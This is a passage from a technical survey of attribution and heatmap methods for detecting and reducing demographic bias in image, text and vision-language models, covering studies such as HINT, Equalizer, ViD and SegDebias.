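where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can reduce this sum because the heatmap is itself a function of the model's weights. The engineer needs masks for the training images, or at least a second heatmap to push away from, and has to be able to retrain the model.

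Removing a head or an SAE feature requires neither masks nor retraining. Gandelsman and colleagues, for example, ablated location heads to make CLIP less dependent on the backgrounds in Waterbirds. But removing a component, unlike masking one image, affects every image, including photographs where a caption should say "woman".

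## Biases that attributions miss or misplace

An engineer who masks, penalises or removes whatever an attribution picks out will also act on the attribution's mistakes. A heatmap can miss a cue that the model uses or highlight one that it doesn't use. To check, the engineer can change only that cue and see whether the model's answer changes. Attributions are good evidence of what the model relies on if they are large for cues that change the answer when altered and small for cues that don't.

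Swapping a person's apparent gender is hard in photographs because it changes many pixels. In text, replacing one word is often enough, so some of the clearest evidence comes from text-only models.

### Explanations and fairness in hate speech detection

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets and left out those with slurs, since a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic. They fine-tuned two small language models (BERT and RoBERTa) and prompted two larger ones (Llama 3.2 and Qwen3).

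For each comment, they replaced the group word, for example "black" with "white", and recorded how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They call this change individual unfairness:

$$\text{IU}(x) = \left| f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}(x^{(g')}) \right|$$

Here $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the class the model first predicted, $g$ is the group in the comment, $G$ is the set of groups and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten for group $g'$. The paper then computed attributions for the group word with 14 variants of explanation methods and measured how well they correlated with individual unfairness.

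Their first question was whether explanations detect biased predictions. The best ones did, at least in BERT. These are some of the correlations for race on Civil Comments:

| Attribution of the group word | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (delete the word), absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, vector length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |
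| Gradient, vector length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion is similar to the swap itself, so its good result in BERT is not very surprising. The gap between the two gradient rows is more instructive because it shows that the same gradients can be fairly informative or almost useless, depending on how an engineer condenses them. A language model represents a word as a long vector, and the gradient has one value for each number in it. Positive and negative values cancel when averaged, while the length of the gradient vector reflects their size regardless of sign.

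A standard faithfulness test, which masks the words with the highest attributions and measures how far the prediction falls, would not have identified the better version. On Qwen3, averaged integrated gradients scored higher on this test than the vector-length version (14.2 against 12.3) but tracked individual unfairness much worse. Asking Qwen3 whether bias had influenced its answers did not help either. It answered yes for only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and those predictions were less sensitive to the swap than the rest.

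The second question was whether explanations can help select a fair model. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each small model and four of each large one, most of them debiased. They ranked the versions by the average attribution of group words on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on the test set. No explanation method consistently matched simply measuring individual unfairness on the validation set. The explanations were worse than a random ranking at picking the fairest version. The researchers suspect that debiasing changes the attributions, which makes them hard to compare between models.

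Finally, they tested whether explanations help train fairer models by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes attribution to group words. This substantially narrowed the gap in false negatives (toxic comments that the model labels harmless) for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. However, they chose the penalty's strength separately for each fairness measure, so the improvements on different measures may come from different models.

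These results support using attributions to find suspicious predictions within one model, if someone has checked the method against actual swaps. They apply only partly to images, because Wang and colleagues had a list of group words, and no such list exists for the pixels that make a person look male or old.

### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

Researchers had doubts about heatmaps well before this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for image classifiers without a language component. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. In the other, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. A heatmap that explains what a model has learned should change a lot in both cases.

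Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap even when all the weights were random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which requires no training. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible for much longer. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the heatmap of a largely random network for a good explanation.

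Later work qualified these conclusions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Conversely, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task.

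The result of the random-weights test also depends on how the heatmaps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) repeated the test on a small vision transformer for medical images. The model's built-in heatmaps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure on that measure, but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

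*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tried to use CLIP's attention to tell whether an image was relevant to a question. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, ranked a relevant image above an irrelevant one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder attended to prominent patches whether or not they matched the question. Faces are often prominent, so attention on a face is weak evidence that it affected the answer.

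Grad-ECLIP, the CLIP heatmap method from the previous section, is also disputed. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) replaced the multiple attention heads in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder with a single head, and the altered model could no longer determine whether an image and a text matched. A heatmap that relies on this simplification would explain a different model from the one in use.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

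A heatmap is easier to read for someone who already suspects a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the reader has no such suspicion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added an artificial cue to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. For normal models, the figure was below 10%.

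A similarity score measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. Two random images score nearly 0, and anything above 0.75 is high. On dog photographs with a tag, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the normal model, which ignored it. The difference was larger on the hand X-rays (0.67 against 0.46), but the normal model's heatmap still partly highlighted a tag that had no effect on its answer. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

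An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. On such images, heatmaps from the two kinds of model were only weakly similar (0.35 for integrated gradients on the hand X-rays). Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods fail here, and I think that is right for an engineer who has no normal model for comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, based on comparisons between models with and without a spurious cue.

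Adebayo and colleagues also showed 200 people a dog breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. About half had trained a machine-learning model. None of the explanations led participants who hadn't been warned about spurious cues to conclusively reject the faulty model. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV, a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance, lowered the median rating to 2, while heatmaps left it at 3. The researchers therefore advise using heatmaps to confirm a specific suspicion about a visible cue, on images that contain the cue and for the class associated with it.

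*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns in questions about real images, and 15 large VLMs frequently relied on them. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unanticipated associations without a predefined classification task and gives them meaningful labels, which it says an earlier heatmap-based method could not do.

Some cues are invisible even to a person who knows about them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixels. They trained image encoders with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million web images each, with a weak, natural or strong link between camera settings and caption topic. The stronger the link, the more the camera interfered with the encoder's ability to match images by content. They did not test demographic groups. But if photographs of one group tended to come from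 cheaper cameras, these traces could act as a proxy for the group, and a heatmap would have no particular region to highlight because the traces would be spread over the whole image.

### Several attributes in the same pixels

An accurate heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which feature in that area the model uses. Suppose one model calls a face "welcoming" because of a smile and another because the person looks young. Both give a high score to a photograph of a smiling young woman. Covering the area around her mouth hides both the smile and the smooth skin, so both scores fall and the two heatmaps can be identical. Only the second model discriminates by age, and telling the two apart requires a different photograph, such as one of a smiling older woman.

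*Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), which studies age bias in image-only models that recognise facial expressions, aligns the heatmaps of many faces to a common layout and averages them for each expression. The averages can show that a model uses the mouth to recognise happiness, but not whether it responds to the raised corners or to the wrinkles beside them. Serianni and colleagues had the same problem with their heatmaps for eyeglasses and gender.

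Localisation tests check whether a heatmap falls on the object that a prompt names. Zhao and colleagues, who used these tests on Grad-ECLIP, caution that they do not measure faithfulness. A heatmap can also leave out a feature because of its colour. *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (2019) reports that dark attributes of faces often did not show up in the heatmaps. In a test with a black square, the model's internal score for the square was clearly higher when the square was present, but the heatmap highlighted only parts of its edges.

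Internal features can separate attributes that share the same pixels, since one feature may respond to smiles and another to age. But attributions to these features also need to be checked. When Dreyer and colleagues deleted CLIP's internal features in order of attribution, gradient-based attributions predicted the effect more reliably than how strongly a feature was active or how well it aligned with the text.

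### Two cues that can replace each other

Attribution methods can also disagree when none of them has made an error. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a person has long hair and $x_2$ be 1 if they wear pink scrubs, and suppose a model's "nurse" score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Either cue alone is enough for the full score, so a photograph with both cues ($x_1 = x_2 = 1$) still has $f = 1$.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero follow the path $(\alpha, \alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The sum of the inputs is $2\alpha$, so the score rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and is flat afterwards. The gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second:

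$$\text{IG}_1 = \text{IG}_2 = (1-0)\left(\int_0^{0.5} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0\, d\alpha\right) = 0.5$$

The two attributions add up to 1, the whole score. The local gradient, however, is 0 for both inputs, because at the photograph itself $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, well above the point where the score stops rising. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0. Deleting only one cue doesn't change the score either, because $f(0,1) = f(1,0) = 1$. Deleting both cues lowers the score to 0.

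| Method | Long hair | Pink scrubs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Local gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting one cue | 0 | 0 |

For a person in blue scrubs ($x_2 = 0$), long hair alone raises the score from 0 to 1, so an engineer who relied on the last two rows would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither cue. If the engineer instead acted on the first row and removed only the hair cue, the score for this photograph would not change, because the scrubs would still produce the full score.

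Finding such substitutes requires deleting cues in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly, with 1,024 possible subsets for ten cues. It also helps to test photographs that contain only one of the suspected cues. The swap has the same weakness as single deletions, because changing the hair alone may have no effect if the model can also infer gender from clothing.

### Models that conceal a sensitive feature

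The failures described so far were unintentional, but a developer can also make attributions misleading on purpose. Researchers have shown this with classifiers for tabular data, where race or gender is a column. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) targeted two popular methods that vary a model's inputs and measure how its output changes. It showed that a biased classifier could fool both methods on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to make these methods harder to fool.

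In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) retrained classifiers so that six explanation methods at once, including integrated gradients, rated a sensitive feature as unimportant. On the Adult dataset, integrated gradients ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people before retraining and about five afterward. Accuracy on new data fell by only 2.7 points. The retrained classifiers were still more accurate than ones without access to the feature's values, which suggests that they still used it. Their fairness changed unpredictably, improving on some datasets and worsening on others.

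Hidden bias is a concern even when nobody intends to deceive, because Wang and colleagues modelled their debiasing penalty on the one that Dimanov and colleagues used for concealment. A falling attribution may mean that the model has stopped using a feature, or only that its output has become flat near the training examples. Wang and colleagues got better results by tuning the penalty for fairness instead of accuracy. When they rechecked the debiased models, occlusion and most attributions based on vector length still detected biased predictions, but attention-based ones became much less reliable, especially in models whose training had penalised attention. An engineer who trains against one attribution should therefore check the result with a different one, and with actual swaps.

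Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another even when no one has manipulated them. Ghassemi and co-authors (2022) audited simple models meant to imitate a black-box model in finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. The simple models matched the black-box model significantly better for some protected groups than for others.

### Disparities without a misplaced cue

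A model can produce a disparity between groups even when the attribution for the sensitive attribute is zero. Dimanov and colleagues give an example with five people, four mature and one young, and a model that ignores age. The model classifies all four mature people correctly, two of whom deserve the good outcome. The young person also deserves it, but the model denies it because of another feature. The share of deserving people who get the good outcome is therefore 100% for the mature and 0% for the young, the largest possible equal opportunity gap, while the attribution for age is exactly zero. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) makes the general point that if a model does not use the sensitive attribute, users can learn little about its fairness from its explanation.

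Biased test labels can make a model look biased even when it doesn't use gender cues. Suppose annotators wrongly labelled 30 of 100 female doctors as nurses but labelled all the men correctly. A model that classified everyone correctly from coats and stethoscopes alone would appear to make 30 errors on women and none on men. Its heatmaps would highlight the same features for both groups and would not show that the test labels were wrong. A model trained on such labels might instead learn to use gender cues to reproduce the annotators' errors. Attribution could then find those cues, but the labels would still need correcting.

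Scarce data can cause errors even when a model uses the right parts of a picture, as may happen with older doctors if the training set contains few of them. Poor image quality can have the same effect, for instance if a camera underexposes darker skin and loses detail the model needs. In both cases, the heatmap may cover the correct region, and masking the rest of the picture would not supply the missing information.

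Wang and colleagues measured a large gap in errors between groups in a model whose predictions barely changed when the group word was swapped. They trained BERT with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of comments with the groups swapped. For race on Civil Comments, the average effect of swapping the group word fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. Yet the gap in false negatives between comments about black and white people rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in false positives rose from 0.5 to 5.9. In RoBERTa, the same technique reduced the effect of the swap from 2.56 to 0.82 points and left the gap in false negatives almost unchanged, at about 16. The experiment does not identify the cause. Other words may reveal the group, the labels may be less consistent for one group, or the comments about one group may be harder to classify.

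One response is to change what the attribution explains. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) divides a measure of unfairness among the features, whereas most methods divide a single prediction. For a model that sorts doctors from nurses, this might show that its use of white coats contributes most to the gap between men and women. An engineer would still have to check whether the training data had too few women in white coats or contained wrong labels.

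## Steering the model toward the relevant parts of the image

A captioning model may write "man" because a photograph contains a snowboard, or a bird classifier may output "waterbird" because the photograph contains a lake. Both models rely on the wrong part of the image. An engineer who can mark the right part, by hand or with another model, can train the original model until its output depends mainly on that part. The engineer can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the image, or the flow of attention inside the model, each time the model runs.

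### Penalising gradients in irrelevant regions

An early version of the training approach comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, who worked with small classifiers without a language component. Someone first marks the inputs that should not matter. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ (a pixel, for instance) is irrelevant in training example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

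$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last discourages large weights $\theta_i$. The middle term squares the gradient of the log probabilities at every marked input, so training pushes that gradient toward 0.

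The opposite approach would require large gradients in the relevant region. Ross and colleagues decided against it because a confident model often has small gradients even for features it uses, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

Their clearest test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network reached 96% on ordinary digits. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to the level for ordinary digits.

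The penalty strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. Engineers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but when the held-out images contain the same shortcut, accuracy is highest with no penalty. This happens with photographs of doctors and nurses, because using long hair to tell them apart also improves accuracy on held-out images from the same web collection. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

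A penalised model may also learn a different shortcut. On a toy dataset where either of two rules gave the right answer, marking the pixels behind one rule made the network learn the other. Fifty marked examples, 0.2% of the data, were enough as long as every training batch included some. Both rules were valid in that dataset, but a model that predicts occupations and is penalised for using hair might switch to another shortcut, such as pink scrubs.

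*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap et al., 2022) uses CLIP to avoid marking thousands of photographs by hand. Its method, GALS, computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for a prompt such as "a photo of a bird" and rescales it to between 0 and 1. It then trains an image-only classifier with a similar gradient penalty, which is strongest where the heatmap values are low. In a version of Waterbirds where the background matched the class in every training image, worst-group accuracy improved by 15%. In a classifier of apparent gender, fairness metrics improved by a relative 41% to 45%. However, the heatmaps have only 7 by 7 cells, and any mistakes in them become part of the classifier's training.

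### Hiding the person from a captioning model

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a captioning model, Equalizer, by hiding the person in some images. The model learns to treat "man" and "woman" as equally likely when the person is hidden, and to choose between them when the person is visible. The researchers did not want to rely on a model's explanations during training, because how to explain visual decisions was still an open research problem.

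The MSCOCO dataset, which they used, comes with an outline of every person. They filled each outline with the image's average pixel value to make a second copy $I'$ of the photograph $I$. Let $w$ and $m$ be the probabilities of "woman" and "man" at the place in the caption where the gendered word belongs. The Appearance Confusion Loss is

$$|w(I') - m(I')|$$

which is 0 when the two words are equally likely. The Confident Loss applies to the original photograph. For an image of a woman it is

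$$\frac{m(I)}{w(I)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A model that gives "man" a probability of 0.2, "woman" 0.5 and "person" 0.3 has a loss of about 0.4. Moving half of the probability of "man" to "person" would lower the loss to 0.2, so the model can still use neutral words.

The researchers compared Equalizer with the same captioning model after ordinary training:

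| Caption | Women, ordinary | Women, Equalizer | Men, ordinary | Men, Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | 46.3% | 57.4% | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| Wrong gender | 34.1% | 13.0% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| No gender | 19.6% | 29.6% | 20.7% | 36.4% |

The share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 12.8% to 7.0%, and all the improvement came from images of women. Equalizer used the correct gendered word for men less often than before, mainly because it more often chose a neutral one. This isn't necessarily a loss, since annotators sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender wasn't visible. When Burns and colleagues labelled each image as man, woman or neutral by majority vote of its five annotators, Equalizer was more accurate than the other models.

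The drop in error came less from the masks than from the Confident Loss, which doesn't use them. On its own, the Confident Loss reduced the error to 7.6%, while the Appearance Confusion Loss, which does use the masks, reduced it only to 9.6%. The masks had a clearer effect on where in the image the evidence came from. For images of men, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the person 34% of the time after ordinary training, 40% with the Confident Loss alone and 45% with both losses, so it still fell elsewhere in more than half of these images. Equalizer also still produced about twice as many male captions as female ones when the person was hidden.

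Umbrellas appear more often with women in MSCOCO. In photographs with umbrellas, Equalizer reduced the share of wrong genders from 30% to 18%, but its ratio of female to male captions was further from the truth (off by 2.3 instead of 1.1). The person mask also includes clothing, so Equalizer can write "woman" because of a dress, which Burns and colleagues say may not be appropriate for all applications. The error rate and ratio cover only gendered words, and later studies found gender bias in the captions as a whole.

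### HINT and the difference between attention and reliance

Models that answer questions about images often rely on the question alone. Asked what colour the bananas are, a model may answer "yellow" when the bananas in the picture are green. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to correct this with records of where people look. The records came from an earlier study in which volunteers sharpened only the parts of a blurred photograph they needed to answer a question. They covered about 6% of the training data.

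The model in this experiment, UpDn, receives an image as a set of regions from an object detector. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) gives each region $k$ a human importance score

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k) + E_{\text{out}}(k)}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average human attention inside and outside the region. The model's own importance score $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the numbers that describe the region. The two scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only their order. It finds every pair of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order to people and adds the size of the disagreement to the loss:

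$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',r)\ \text{misranked}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

The main test was VQA-CP, a dataset in which the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport...?" might be "tennis" in the training set and "volleyball" in the test set. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%.

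UpDn also computes attention weights, which determine how much of each region's information reaches the later layers. Aligning those weights with the human records is a simpler method, but with the same ranking loss it gave an accuracy of 39.4%, no better than without the alignment.

Selvaraju and colleagues give two reasons for supervising gradients rather than attention. First, attention weights come early in the computation, so the later layers can receive the right region and still answer "yellow" because of a learned association. Training the attention weights does not directly change those layers, whereas the gradient depends on every layer between the region and the answer. Second, attention is a poor predictor of which regions affect the answer. When the researchers removed regions one at a time, the resulting changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.10 with attention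 and 0.48 with gradients.

HINT modestly improved grounding, which is how far an answer depends on the relevant part of the image. On standard questions, the rank correlation between the model's gradients and human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18.

### The same gains from random regions

If HINT works because it directs the model to the right regions, directing the model to the wrong ones should fail. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* by training HINT with random scores and with the human scores reversed, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important.

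| Training | Accuracy on VQA-CP test questions |
|---|---|
| UpDn without HINT | 40.1% |
| HINT with human scores | 48.2% |
| HINT with reversed scores | 48.0% |
| HINT with random scores | 48.1% |
| Simple penalty without any regions | 48.9% |

A second method, SCR, gave the same pattern. The differences between relevant, reversed and random regions were not statistically significant for either method.

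They argue that any such disturbance weakens the model's learned preference for answers that were common in training. This raises test accuracy on VQA-CP because the common answers change between training and test. HINT's accuracy on the training questions did fall, from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a dataset where the common answers stay the same, HINT reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% when training used only questions with human records. The penalty in the last row of the table is an extreme case of such a disturbance. It pushes the scores of all answers toward zero, including the correct ones, and it worked even when applied to just 1% of the data.

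The human scores did make some difference. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the region with the largest gradient was among the three most relevant. HINT's correct answers passed this test more often with human scores than with reversed or random ones, but even with human scores, only 30% of them passed.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that such experiments rarely test grounding methods fairly. A model can't learn to rely on a cow if the object detector has labelled it a horse or missed it. In their experiments on GQA, a dataset that lists the objects each question refers to, the detector's output contained everything necessary for only 30% of the training questions. The usual way of choosing relevant regions, by their overlap with the right location, made this worse because it marked an average of 5.4 objects per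 question, fewer than half of which had the right content.

They added missing objects to the training data and corrected wrong labels, then tested the models on questions for which the detector had found everything. As in VQA-CP, the common answers differed between training and testing. The table compares this with the usual procedure. VisFIS is a later method that combines several training objectives.

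| Procedure | No grounding method | Attention alignment | HINT | VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training, all test questions | 43.2% | 42.3% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| Repaired training, complete test questions | 62.5% | 66.2% | 64.2% | 68.8% |

Under the usual procedure, attention alignment and HINT did slightly worse than no grounding method at all. Under the repaired procedure, every method helped, and attention alignment, which had failed in the HINT experiments, gained more than HINT. Attention alignment reached 64.0% with repaired data and regions chosen only by location. More accurate regions added another two points, which a pure forgetting effect would not explain.

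The two results are compatible. If most training questions lack the necessary object, human scores often point to the wrong content, so it is not surprising that random scores work just as well. Repaired data alone raised accuracy on the complete test questions from 55.9% to 62.5%, a larger gain than most of the methods gave, but the repair used annotations that an engineer seldom has.

Engineers working on bias should therefore run the random-region control and test grounding separately from accuracy. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) proposes counting an answer as grounded only if it stays the same when the model receives just the relevant objects and changes when it receives just the irrelevant ones.

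### Does more attention to the image reduce bias?

In models like LLaVA, stereotypes can also come from the language model. It might call a female guard "he" because guards in its training text were usually men. Two papers from September 2026 disagree about whether shifting attention toward the image can prevent this.

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, argue that it can. In a transformer, each token collects information from other tokens according to

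$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

where $QK^\top$ measures how well each token's query matches the other tokens' keys, $d_k$ is the length of these vectors and $V$ holds the information to pass on. The mask $M$ is the part that ViD changes. An entry of 0 leaves a connection alone and an entry of −∞ cuts it. ViD favours connections through which words collect information from the image and suppresses those that run the other way, so that stereotypes in the text cannot colour the image tokens. It requires no training. Its strength can differ between the early, middle and late layers, and the late ones had the greatest influence.

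ViD's main score runs from 0 to 1, and the paper's tables and text treat 1 as ideal. The printed formula is reversed, with 0 for a correct gender and 1 for a wrong one, so the comparison here follows the tables and text. With ViD, LLaVA's score rose from 0.67 to 0.998 on MSCOCO images, from 0.927 to 0.993 on FACET and from 0.966 to 0.980 on FairFace, a set of face photographs. ViD also reduced a separate measure of occupational bias, where lower is better, by 14.7%.

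The main score excludes answers that name no gender. Unmodified LLaVA always named one, but with ViD it did so for only 91% to 95% of images. When neutral answers count as wrong, the share of correct answers with ViD is still much higher on MSCOCO, at 0.91, but on FairFace it drops to 0.93, below the unmodified model's score. This scoring is too strict, because a neutral answer is often right, but it shows that the small gain on FairFace could come entirely from excluding those answers. Another model, Shikra, got slightly worse on FACET (from 0.918 to 0.890), but it originally named a gender for only 5% of those images, so the comparison is not very informative.

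The experiments also give limited support to the proposed mechanism. Zhao and colleagues describe ViD's causal model as a conceptual heuristic and use it to argue that letting image tokens collect information from words would bring the bias back. But when they allowed attention in both directions, the score was 0.994, about the same as ViD's 0.991. ViD's advantage was that LLaVA named a gender more often with it (96% of images against 90%).

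Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, studied how language influences a VLM's answers in a task unrelated to gender. The model must complete a sentence such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the photograph, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. Without the image, the model guesses "volleyball". Fang and colleagues call a case biased if the model keeps its wrong guess after seeing the image, and unbiased if it corrects the guess.

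They then asked each model three kinds of simpler question about the same photographs. For a photograph of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, they asked whether anyone was playing soccer, whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer. Averaged over four models, accuracy on the first two kinds was about 10 points lower in biased cases than in unbiased ones. On the third kind, which requires the model to reject a misleading combination, it was 34 points lower. Gemma 3 4B, for example, recognised the correct object in 93% of biased cases but rejected the false combinations in only 16%.

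Fang and colleagues conclude that more attention to the image cannot by itself keep a model from relying on language, because the misleading volleyball is in the image too. They inferred this from the models' answers and did not change attention, though they cite other studies in which manipulating attention failed to remove the bias. The right answer to the last kind of question is always "no", so a general tendency to say yes may explain some of the low scores, but it would not easily explain why models did so much worse on biased cases than on unbiased ones.

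They also measured how strongly the text alone favours the wrong word:

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\text{wrong word})}{P(\text{wrong word}) + P(\text{right word})}$$

If the text-only model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and "soccer" 0.02, $p_{\text{ling}}$ is 0.97. Among cases where a model had answered all the simpler questions correctly, its final accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when $p_{\text{ling}}$ was at least 0.99, though some of these groups contained fewer than 60 cases. Still, the models sometimes completed a sentence incorrectly after showing that they could identify everything relevant in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found the same weakness in attention alignment.

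ViD's results show a reduction in bias, and Fang and colleagues deny only that attention is sufficient, so the two papers are largely compatible. The effect of putting more weight on the image depends largely on where the misleading cue is. It should help if LLaVA calls a guard "he" because of the word "guard", but it could strengthen the stereotype if LLaVA calls a nurse "she" because of pink scrubs. Running ViD on photographs that differ only in the colour of the scrubs would test this, but neither paper includes such an experiment.

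### Neutralising the rest of the image

A mask can remove misleading visual cues from an image if we know which region contains them, and a heatmap can help find that region. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) builds on existing tools for finding groups of photographs on which an image classifier does badly. Two of these tools cluster the photographs' CLIP embeddings. ViG-Bias first removes everything outside the region highlighted by the classifier's Grad-CAM heatmap, so the clusters depend more on what the classifier used. This improved three such tools on CelebA, Waterbirds and a third dataset.

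SegDebias, the method of Wu and Cai, works from the other direction, starting with the region that the task is about. It has four steps:

1. The engineer names the target, such as the bird in Waterbirds or the hair in CelebA.
2. An object detector draws a box around the target, and a segmentation model traces its exact outline. For hair, the researchers used a model that divides faces into parts.
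3. The method blanks out the target and adjusts the remaining pixels until CLIP finds them equally similar to every class prompt.
4. It puts the target back into the adjusted image, and CLIP classifies the result as usual.

The third step does most of the work. With $b$ for the image without its target, $f$ for CLIP's image encoder and $t_i$ for the embedding of prompt $i$, it looks in essence for a change $\delta$ to the background that minimises

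$$\sum_{i<j}\big[\cos(f(b+\delta),\,t_i) - \cos(f(b+\delta),\,t_j)\big]^2$$

For a lake, this means altering its pixels until it matches "waterbird" and "landbird" equally well. The search stops when the two similarities differ by less than 0.001, which takes under 70 milliseconds on average. A threshold this small makes sense because CLIP multiplies similarities by a large scale factor.

The results for the CLIP model ViT-L/14 were:

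| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| CLIP with SegDebias | 71.6% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 85.1% |

Worst-group accuracy rose considerably on both datasets, but average accuracy on CelebA fell by 2.5 points. In two smaller CLIP models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by about 9 to 11 points, while average accuracy fell by 5 and 8 points.

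Wu and Cai also tried simpler replacements for the background. Removing it entirely gave a worst-group accuracy of 56.5%. Putting the bird on a random, unadjusted background gave 64.3%, so about 19 of the 26 points gained on Waterbirds did not require step 3. Filling the background with a different kind of noise gave only 33.9%, worse than leaving the photograph unchanged, so a meaningless background is evidently not always neutral for CLIP. The adjustment in step 3 guards against this, but it balances the background in isolation. CLIP processes the bird and the background together, so the combined image may not be equally neutral.

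### Why a mask can separate a bird from water but not gender from hair colour

Waterbirds is ideal for region masks because its creators pasted birds onto backgrounds, so each pixel belongs to either the bird or the background, and the bird's pixels contain no water. Petryk and colleagues state explicitly that GALS assumes this kind of division, treating every pixel as either relevant or irrelevant to the task.

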